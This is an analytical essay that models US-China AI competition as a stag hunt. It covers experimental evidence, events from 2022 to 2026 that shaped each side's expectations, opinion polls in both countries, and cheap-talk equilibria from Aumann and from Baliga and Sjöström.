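Multiplying every payoff in these experiments by a million would leave the critical probability unchanged, so the small sums matter less than they seem to. But real stakes also differ in their proportions. A student who holds back alone loses a few pounds, whereas a government may fear losing its independence, which makes the loss from being left behind larger relative to the other payoffs.

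Repeated dealings favoured restraint in both van Huyck and colleagues' fixed pairs and the preventive-war game. Washington and Beijing will certainly keep dealing with each other, but if one of them expects a decisive lead within a year or two, it may treat the next decision as the last that counts. Single-choice experiments then become the better guide. Laboratory players also see far more than governments do. In the AI race experiment, players could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, and they still chose Unsafe more often than not.

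The human volunteers in the race-game and arms-race experiments each decided alone. A government decides through ministries and advisers, who might reason several steps further than a student would about what each side fears the other will do. Committees may also catch errors, or let a hawkish faction block restraint.

Talk worked very well in the laboratory, but this result is the hardest to carry over to governments. The experimenter told Khan's players that only one person in ten was a committed racer. No government knows the chance that its rival is one, and a friendly message is much less reassuring to a side that thinks the chance might be one in two.

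## Events that changed US and Chinese expectations, 2022 to mid-2026

Governments have to infer from events how likely their rival is to race. An expectation shock is an event that sharply changes one side's estimate of this likelihood. An event counts as one only if a change in costs or capabilities isn't enough to explain what that side does next.

### Telling a changed belief from a changed payoff

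In the first stag hunt example, a government races if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above one-third. Suppose it puts the chance at 20% and holds back. Evidence that the rival has a secret crash programme might raise its estimate to 40%, and it would then race. But if a technical advance cut the government's cost of racing from 4 to 2.5, the critical probability would fall to 17%, and it would race with its estimate still at 20%. Outsiders would see the government speed up in both cases, but only the first involves an expectation shock.

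| Evidence before and after | Sign of a changed expectation | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Officials attribute a new plan to the rival | They need a reason for a policy they already wanted |
| Budgets | Money goes to projects that make sense only if the rival races | The technology has become cheaper or more useful |
| Leaders' speeches | Leaders describe the rival's aims differently | They are addressing a different audience |
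| Markets | Investors buy companies that would profit from a state-led race | Investors have learned something about profits |

Timing helps too, because a policy that came before an event can't be a response to it. But most of the events below changed payoffs and beliefs together, so the two effects are hard to separate. For example, if one side learns that a discovery has made racing cheaper for the other, it has good reason to expect more racing.

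### The chip controls and ChatGPT

American policy had long been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned this "sliding scale" and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Three weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's access to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Officials justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, its surveillance of its own citizens and its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

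China had published that aim in 2017, so Washington was acting on an existing belief rather than reacting to new Chinese behaviour when it imposed the controls. The controls did, however, give Beijing new information about the United States. China's Commerce Ministry strongly opposed them, as Liu (2022) reported in *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*. In the China Semiconductor Industry Association's *中国半导体行业协会对美国商务部两项新的出口管制规定的声明* (2022), the country's chip makers complained more about lost trust than lost sales. They said the controls would make the industry's future uncertain and damage decades of friendly cooperation.

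In March 2023 Xi Jinping told political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States had subjected China to all-round containment, encirclement and suppression. Wenhui Bao (2023), a Shanghai newspaper, printed the remark in its official Chinese summary of the speech. Xi was describing the previous five years, which included a trade war and earlier measures against Chinese companies, so the chip controls were only part of what he meant. The remark still meets the test because it is a claim about American intentions.

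The controls were meant to make AI development harder for China, and in the stag hunt a higher cost of racing favours restraint. If they raised China's cost from 4 to 5, its critical probability, the chance of an American race above which China would race too, would rise from 33% to 44%. But if they also raised China's estimate of that chance from 30% to 50%, China would switch from restraint to racing despite the higher cost.

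OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials then grew increasingly worried about AGI, and the idea spread in Washington that it might arrive soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. This idea made the prize for winning a race look larger. American officials could fear a Chinese AGI programme without evidence of one, since they could reason that China would want the prize too.

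In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, concluded that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI" and take account of the risks, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. The translation may overstate this, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI". Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, nevertheless saw a shift in the government's views, and found that policymakers regarded computing power as a major obstacle, one that the chip controls had just made bigger.

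The export controls probably changed what Beijing expected the US to do, while both countries reacted to ChatGPT mostly because of its real capability. China's renewed push for self-sufficiency looks like the first step of a spiral, but China had already been investing in its own chips for more than a decade, and a country can want its own chips without wanting to be the first to build AGI.

### Four days in November 2024

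On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which should have lowered expectations of racing. Those expectations should have risen again on 19 November, when a commission that advises Congress called for a crash programme to build AGI.

The nuclear statement came after the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone poorly. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. After that failure, any public agreement was mildly surprising. Sun (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, counts the period as one of constructive progress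 in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*. Sun has proposed extending the nuclear commitment to other nuclear powers and working out how to apply it in practice.

The statement made one frightening use of AI somewhat less likely, but neither government behaved as if it now expected the other to slow down. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published after the 2026 summit, describes a two-year freeze in direct official engagement on AI safety after Geneva. The United States hosted an international meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

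The first of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025 and found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China.

The commission has no power to spend money or direct the Pentagon, and a Chinese planner who knew that would have heavily discounted its proposal as a forecast of American policy. China's later actions show little sign of alarm. Its main AI plan of the following year doesn't mention AGI, and as of 2026 Transformer had found no concerted government move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would need.

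The proposal looks more like domestic lobbying. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. His fears may be sincere, but companies had been promoting the same fear for years. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

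### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned nearly as well as the best American ones and seemed to have cost much less to build. The Biden administration had relied on limiting China's access to chips to keep it behind. R1 suggested that Chinese developers could get further with fewer chips than American officials had assumed.

This was primarily news about capability. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day because investors thought AI developers might need fewer chips. If investors had mainly expected a race between governments, they would have had a reason to buy Nvidia's shares, since such a race would need enormous numbers of chips.

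In Washington, people used R1 to argue for things they already wanted. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said it showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. In a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after R1's release, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defence contractor, told Trump that America must win "the AI War", as he had been arguing for years.

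In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018 according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). According to the official summary, reprinted in the Zhejiang Department of Transport's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi told his colleagues to "face up to the gap" and redouble their efforts. He wanted the whole nation's resources concentrated on advanced chips and basic software that China could control itself. He also called for better regulation and for AI that was beneficial, safe and fair.

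Seven months later, Chhabra (2025) cited the speech in his US Senate testimony as Anthropic's head of national security, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He called Xi's words a rare admission of vulnerability and said they showed that China was mobilising vast resources to catch up with and surpass the United States. He asked for tighter chip controls. He also quoted Xi as wanting to "firmly seize the initiative in AI", followed by an ellipsis. In the Chinese text, Xi wants the initiative in AI "development and governance", and just before that he calls for improving the system of regulation.

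This exchange comes closer to a spiral than anything that happened in the week of R1's release. The controls made Xi more anxious about foreign chips, he responded by calling for self-reliance, and an American witness cited his call as a reason for more controls. The exchange also shows how hard it is to separate a spiral from lobbying. Chhabra had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and may well have believed what he said, but he was also speaking for a company that would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Chhabra did not invent China's ambition, though, since Xi did say that the country had to win an advantage in AI.

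### Two national plans and an offer of chips

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring a race for global dominance. The race was partly commercial. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. The plan's measures included removing regulations, building data centres faster and buying more AI for the government, especially the military.

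The industry had already wanted many of these measures. OpenAI's submission to the officials drafting the plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Chinese behaviour seems unlikely to have made all of those measures necessary. Domestic lobbying explains the plan's contents better than a new belief about China does.

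Days after the American plan, China presented an action plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. In August it issued AI Plus, its plan for spreading AI through the economy. According to Transformer, AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims were growth and coping with an ageing population. If American officials had expected China to rush to AGI, this was a reason to think it less likely. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 went only slightly further, with a promise to explore ways of developing general AI.

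Chhabra instead treated the worldwide spread of Chinese AI as a second front in the same contest, where China was using the advantages it had while it caught up at the frontier. On that view, AI Plus is not evidence of restraint. The disagreement is partly about what counts as racing. Two governments competing for customers may both prefer competition to a truce, which would put them in deadlock over market share, but they could still be in a stag hunt over the most dangerous systems.

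In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which is less advanced than its best. The 2022 controls may have pushed Beijing towards self-reliance, but relaxing them did not reverse this. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly issued licences to some Chinese companies, yet no H200s had reached China because the Chinese authorities restricted purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*. An analyst at the Atlantic Council thought Chinese policymakers were ready to accept worse chips for a while so that China could rely on its own.

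Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that expectations are easier to damage than to repair. Beijing may have expected this administration or the next to cut off the supply again. Or it may just have wanted to protect Chinese chip makers from a better product, in which case it would have refused the H200 however friendly Washington seemed.

### Mythos, the main shock of early 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, is the strongest candidate for the most important shock of the first half of 2026. No other event in those months changed what both governments were doing about AI so quickly. Anthropic had already privately warned senior American officials that the model made large cyberattacks much more likely that year, as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic first gave access to about a dozen partners, all large American companies and organisations.

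Chinese commentators mostly believed the claims. China Electronics News (2026), a trade paper, reported that people in the industry called Mythos "cyber nuclear weapon-grade", and described it as both a pressure and an opportunity for Chinese security companies. Many commentators worried about being left out. In ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC point out that Chinese banks, power companies and hospitals use much of the same software in which Mythos found flaws. Anthropic's partners could see and fix those flaws, while Chinese companies had to search for them on their own.

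In May, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's best-known foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as an example of why managing AI risk had become a global issue, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the effort. But in June, *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), written by an official at the same think tank, called Anthropic's arrangement an "exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed its own technology even more urgently.

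Both conclusions fit the shared-catastrophe table. If Mythos raised both sides' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 50%, restraint would become risk-dominant. But if exclusion from the best models also doubled the loss from falling behind, racing would still be risk-dominant, because the chance of catastrophe above which restraint is risk-dominant would rise from 45% to 75%.

American policy also moved towards both confrontation and talks. In a memo on 23 April, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused organisations based mainly in China of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale, a practice known as distillation. He promised to work with American companies against it, as AP reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai read the memo as an escalation of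 technology controls "in the name of distillation". On 24 April a Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a Chinese participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, argues that Mythos was one very important reason for this turn. The administration had shown little interest in safety talks for more than a year. But several estimates put the best Chinese models only six to twelve months behind, so Washington had to expect a Chinese Mythos soon. If American regulators then delayed such models for testing and Chinese regulators didn't, only the United States would be slowing down. A player in a stag hunt reasons the same way. The timing supports this account, though the summit was going ahead anyway and officials may have wanted something new to announce.

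On 19 May, after the summit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three main achievements and said they were meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The US trade representative said chip controls had not come up.

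The two sides explained the agreement in incompatible ways. Bessent said that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Gao Fei of China Foreign Affairs University argued, in an essay about the wider relationship, that China's strength had made Washington see that containment didn't work (translated by Tracking People's Daily, 2026). If each government thinks its own strength made the other willing to talk, each has a reason to stay strong by continuing to race.

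So Mythos passes the test only in part. It was a real advance in capability, which can explain most of the response in both capitals. But it also changed expectations, by giving American officials a reason to think China might now accept limits and Chinese analysts a reason to think the United States would keep its best models to itself. During the summit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. The distillation memo also partly reflects lobbying, since three large American developers had complained of such copying and stood to gain from a crackdown.

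The better mood was already fading in June. On 12 June the US government barred non-US nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and on 30 June it lifted the ban (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The ban also covered cyber defenders in allied countries, so it revealed little about American plans towards China, but it gave support to Chinese analysts who doubt that any American commitment will last. While the ban was in force, People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026) accused some American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation, despite the two presidents' agreement about six weeks earlier.

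## What publics and elites believe about the rival

The events since 2022 show what Washington and Beijing did, but only indirectly what each expected of the other. Pollsters can ask about expectations directly. To be of use to the stag-hunt model, though, a survey would have to keep four questions apart:

- Do you want your country to race? The answer is about payoffs.
- Do you expect the rival to race? This is the belief that a side compares with its critical probability, the chance of the rival racing above which it would race too.
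- Would you accept restraint if the rival did the same? In a stag hunt, both sides would.
- What do you think the rival believes about you? Fear can spread through this belief even when neither side wants to race.

Most polls ask only whether people want to race.

### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

American pollsters usually ask how fast AI should develop or how much it matters that the United States leads. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on pace by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) covers leadership. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey on both topics. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which voters had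 to choose between caution and speed.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast or too slowly? | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8% |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI? | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
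| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible? | Keep rules 80%, develop quickly 9% |
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | 2025, US adults | Is it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries? | Important 79% |
| Fox News (Balara) | December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully 8 in 10, rapidly 2 in 10 |

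Pew's 43% excludes people who said leadership was somewhat important. Including them brings the figure to 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. Americans broadly want their country to be ahead in AI and want AI to develop more slowly.

These wishes conflict only if leading requires racing. Someone in a stag hunt can want to be ahead and still prefer that both sides hold back. People can also want something without considering it a high priority. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China should be a high priority for the government, while about eight in ten said so of keeping AI under human control.

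The Fox question mentions China only in the option favoring speed, so a voter who would go slowly if China did, and fast if it didn't, had no way to say so.

### What each public expects of the other

Another result from the Gallup survey comes closest to measuring what Americans expect of China. In it, 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already under way. But a person can agree with that and still think China would gladly slow down if America did.

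Pew found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI than the United States, 12% thought the reverse, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. The best Chinese models were still an estimated six to twelve months behind, so many of these people were probably wrong. Beliefs about who is ahead are separate from beliefs about who will race, but they can change how much someone thinks the country would lose by holding back. In September 2025, Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that only 15% of Americans were confident the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade.

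The best evidence from China concerns American intentions in general. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). About 79% said the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise. Only 13% said it wanted healthy competition, and 15% said it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity.

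Containment and racing are separate policies. Washington could restrict chip sales to China while slowing its own AI laboratories, or it could race without trying to contain anyone. The belief that Washington is trying to contain China still matters for restraint, because people who hold it may see an American proposal for both countries to slow down as another way to keep China behind.

The Tsinghua centre also asked how threatening 17 dangers were to China. About 60% of respondents rated strategic competition with the United States a high or very high threat, and about 30% said the same of general or superintelligent AI escaping control. In the shared-catastrophe table, people who fear the rival more than uncontrolled AI have more reason to race. But respondents rated threat, not probability, and strategic competition includes tariffs and Taiwan as well as AI.

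Other surveys confirm the distrust. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* found that 17% of Chinese respondents called the United States a friend. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade with United States*, based on 2,506 interviews between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 73% of respondents saw the United States as a threat to national security. Most of that group agreed that American influence over trade was one source of the threat. Its companion brief, *Threat and Opportunity*, concludes that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat that China can potentially cooperate with. This kind of distrust is compatible with the stag-hunt model, because players don't need to like each other to cooperate.

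### Would people hold back together?

Pollsters have asked more often about restraint by one country alone than by both together. In April 2026, Change Research, an American polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against America's lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. Taken literally, this majority would hold back whatever China did, which is more restraint than a stag hunt calls for. But a voter can want strict rules on how companies use AI without wanting slower development, and losing a lead is less severe than the ruin that many advocates of racing fear. A year earlier, the firm had found majority support for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's AI development.

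In a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, reported in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 55% were in favour of the United States working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and 26% were against. Before answering, the voters read that opponents feared such agreements would slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". The wording raised the possibility that China would race, but not that it would accept the same standards. Support might well be higher on those terms.

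In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Yet 71% thought it more important to keep powerful AI from America's enemies and preserve a strategic advantage than to give developers freedom to innovate. Nobody asked these voters what they would give up if the two aims clashed, or whether China's behaviour would change their minds.

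In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told everyone that analysts saw an AI arms race with China beginning, and gave some people an extra argument about staying ahead or about the dangers of a race. Respondents then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was to work hard at cooperating with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The two sets of answers were almost uncorrelated, so people who agreed with one policy were hardly less likely to agree with the other.

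Some of the people who agreed with both ideas may have had stag-hunt preferences, wanting America to cooperate if China did and compete if China raced. Others may have agreed because each idea sounded sensible. Distinguishing the two groups would have required a question that specified China's choice before asking what America should do.

A survey can help distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma by asking whether people would still want their own country to race if they were sure the rival was holding back. Asking whether they would support a treaty that binds both sides is less informative, because mutual restraint beats a mutual race in both games. A person in a prisoner's dilemma could welcome the treaty and then hope to cheat.

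Public support for international AI regulation is weaker in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to an AI race, than in the five other countries compared in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation. The weaker support could reflect distrust of the rival, but it could equally reflect a preference for national sovereignty unrelated to AI.

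### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Chinese leaders don't answer surveys about their intentions, so analysts infer them from plans, speeches, spending and what company founders say, and they reach different conclusions. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, on the grounds that the American story of a race depends on China racing towards AGI too.

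The sceptics point to what China builds and buys. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies were racing to AGI and China was not. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese companies in 2026 as competing hard to build good models, but mostly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They talk less often about AGI as a turning point in history, though a few people do, such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Four American companies, meanwhile, had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year. As late as October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first.

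Those who think Beijing wants AGI rely more on official texts. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and the AI Plus plan from that August. It argues that Beijing sees frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as supporting each other. If so, China's interest in adoption doesn't show that it has given up on the frontier.

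The point about strategy is fair, but AI Plus is weak evidence for it. Transformer found that the plan doesn't mention AGI, so the Jamestown Foundation has to infer the aim from what the plan encourages.

The wording of the March 2026 five-year plan is better evidence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that in 2017 the Chinese term could safely be read as "general-purpose AI", but the new plan uses a different phrase for general-purpose large models and treats AGI as separate. According to ChinaTalk, many observers had for years been relieved that Beijing seemed to see AI mainly as a source of economic growth, and that relief is now harder to justify.

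The plan makes it hard to argue that Beijing has no interest in AGI. It doesn't show that China is racing, because a government can list a technology among its aims without hurrying to build it or caring much about being first. China's spending doesn't show that it is reluctant to race, either. Brookings attributes the Chinese approach both to Beijing's policy and to constraints on the industry, and a shortage of chips would hold China back whether or not it wanted to race. On present evidence, China is interested in AGI and is not running a visible crash programme to build it, but it is unclear what it would do with many more chips.

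Founders' statements add little to this because Beijing decides how much computing power the state will concentrate and which companies get it, even if Liang and Wu sincerely want AGI.

American leaders' statements are easier to find, but not much easier to interpret. Pew Research Center quotes President Trump as saying that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". This expresses a wish to lead, which much of the public shares, but reveals little about what he expects China to do. He has also said he resists a slowdown because China would gain an advantage. That comes closer to an expectation about China, since it assumes that China wouldn't slow down too. But he has other reasons to oppose limits on American companies, so we can't tell from the remark how likely he thinks China is to race.

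### Why opinion is a poor stand-in for decisions

Poll answers depend on the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Support for a ban on local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% when it was data centres with safety standards. If a poll question describes the situation as a race, that wording may create some of the expectation the poll is meant to measure.

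News has a similar effect. In an experiment within the Tsinghua survey, people who read no news reports gave the United States an average of 41 points out of 100. Negative reports lowered the average to 35, and neutral ones raised it to 50, slightly more than positive ones did. If a few articles can shift ratings that much, a summit or a new round of chip controls could quickly make any survey out of date.

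Chinese respondents may also hesitate to contradict their government. Xi has accused the United States of containment, so the 79% who agree could be expressing a firm conviction, repeating what they have heard or giving the safe answer. Asking whether China should slow its own AI programme would be even more sensitive. American officials have less to fear from a pollster, but they would also avoid answers that undercut their government's position.

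Decision-makers may think differently from poll respondents. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, well-educated, well-paid respondents in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. They are an elite only in a loose sense, since few of them will ever take part in decisions about training runs. In the United States, 64% of adults say AI is moving too fast, but the president argues against slowing it.

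Public opinion can still enter the model by making racing politically riskier. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% of American voters prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, so Beijing could reasonably conclude that racing was becoming riskier for American politicians. Washington would see less of this pressure in China. In a survey covered by Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025), 54% of people there embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. That gives Chinese leaders one less reason to slow down, although liking AI products is different from wanting a race to AGI.

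### The belief nobody has measured

The models depend on how likely decision-makers in Washington think it is that Beijing would race if America held back, and how likely decision-makers in Beijing think it is that America would race if China held back. They also depend on what each group thinks the other's answer is. Nobody has measured either belief. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of AI experts in both countries and predicts many contradictory answers, but the survey would ask about the risks of AI and how to reduce them, not what the experts expect the rival to do.

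Asking officials whether China is racing now would not show what they expect it to do if circumstances changed. If China is racing only because America is, an official could be certain that it is racing and still expect it to stop once America held back. An official could also be right that China isn't racing now but badly wrong to expect the same next year, if only a lack of chips is holding it back.

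Surveys should also ask for the answer as a probability. In the Tsinghua centre's survey, 79% said that the United States wants to contain China. That figure would be the same whether all of those respondents put the chance of an American race at 60% or at 25%. But with the payoffs of the first stag hunt example, where the critical probability is one in three, they would all want China to race in the first case and to hold back in the second.

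Researchers could measure the fourth belief by asking each side to guess the other's answers. For example, American officials might put the chance of China racing against a restrained America at 25% on average, while Chinese officials guess that the American figure is 60%. With the same payoffs, the Americans would be willing to hold back, but the Chinese would expect them to race out of fear, and so would race themselves. Ordinary opinion polls in either country would not reveal this mistake.

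Such a survey would be of little use unless it were confidential, because officials who knew that the rival would read their answers would have a reason to claim they were ready for restraint even if they were not.

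## Reassurance by talk and by costly signals

Officials who would exaggerate their restraint in a survey have the same reason to exaggerate it to a rival government. Whether a government plans to race or hold back, it wants its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to promise restraint.

### Aumann's objection

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit anyone to an action. In 1990 Robert Aumann argued that cheap talk should have no effect in a stag hunt like the following one, which *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) describes. Two players each choose a safe or a cooperative action. They get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If they choose differently, the safe player gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who intends to play safe still wants the other to cooperate, because 8 is more than 7, so he will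 promise to cooperate, just as a player who intends to cooperate would. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate conveys no information about what the players will do.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would work anyway. Much depends on when a player makes up his mind. If he has already decided to play safe, he will lie. If he speaks first, expects the other to believe him and only then decides, he does best by keeping his word, since 9 is more than 8. (Charness found that most pairs cooperated when the sender spoke before choosing, and that behaviour was closer to Aumann's prediction when the sender chose first.)

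This reply is no help against committed racers, who have always made up their minds before they speak.

### Why the toughest and the mildest both speak as doves

Baliga and Sjöström add talk to their model of private costs, where fear of a few committed racers can make everyone race. Each government publicly announces "hawk" or "dove", simultaneously with the other, before choosing whether to race.

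An arrangement in which governments with low racing costs say "hawk" and those with high costs say "dove" would fail. A rival that hears "hawk" will race in self-defence, so the low-cost governments would rather say "dove" too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if governments did sort themselves this way, a race would be certain.

The arrangement that works has two cut-off costs, *c*ₗ and *c*ₕ:

- The toughest governments, with costs below *c*ₗ, say dove and then race. They include all the committed racers.
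- The middle governments, with costs between the two cut-offs, say hawk.
- The mildest governments, with costs above *c*ₕ, say dove and mean it.

If both players say "hawk", both hold back. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both race. If both say "dove", the mildest players hold back and the toughest ones race.

If both players say "hawk", they trust each other. A committed racer would never say "hawk", so each player has learned that the other isn't a committed racer.

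With *F* again the share of possible governments at or below a given cost, the cut-offs solve

[*F*(*c*ₕ) − *F*(*c*ₗ)] *c*ₗ = [1 − *F*(*c*ₕ)] *μ*

[1 − 2(*F*(*c*ₕ) − *F*(*c*ₗ))] *c*ₕ = *F*(*c*ₗ) *d*.

Saying hawk is exactly as good as saying dove and racing for a government at *c*ₗ, and exactly as good as being a sincere dove for a government at *c*ₕ.

Take the earlier case in which *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.1 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Without talk, both sides are certain to race, even though only 1.25% of possible governments are committed racers. With talk, the cut-offs are 1.20 and 1.72, which put about 15% of governments in the toughest group, 7% in the middle and 78% in the mildest. The next table gives the average payoff from each plan to one government of each kind.

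| Cost of racing | Say hawk | Say dove, then race | Say dove, then trust another dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (toughest) | −0.47 | **−0.42** | −1.53 |
| 1.5 (middle) | **−1.40** | −1.42 | −1.59 |
| 5 (mildest) | −4.67 | −4.92 | **−1.82** |

The toughest government will race in nearly any case, so it says dove, which makes its rival hold back 78% of the time, compared with only 7% for hawk. The mildest government also says dove, because it would lose so much by racing that it will accept some risk of betrayal. The middle government finds that risk too high but still wants to avoid a pointless race. It says hawk, which lets it learn exactly what its rival will do and match it.

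Talk works here by ruling out the middle group, through which fear would otherwise spread. After both sides send the dove message, each knows that the other isn't in that group and that the chance it is one of the toughest is 16%. Every government in the mildest group has a critical probability of at least 16.4%, so it can hold back.

By Baliga and Sjöström's Theorem 2, the chance of racing can be brought as close to zero as one likes if *μ*, and with it the share of committed racers, is small enough. In this example, *μ* has to be very small.

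| Committed racers | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 62% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.33% | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

The two equations have no solution if committed racers make up more than about 7.6% of possible governments. In the original example they made up 12.5%, so this kind of talk could not have prevented the race.

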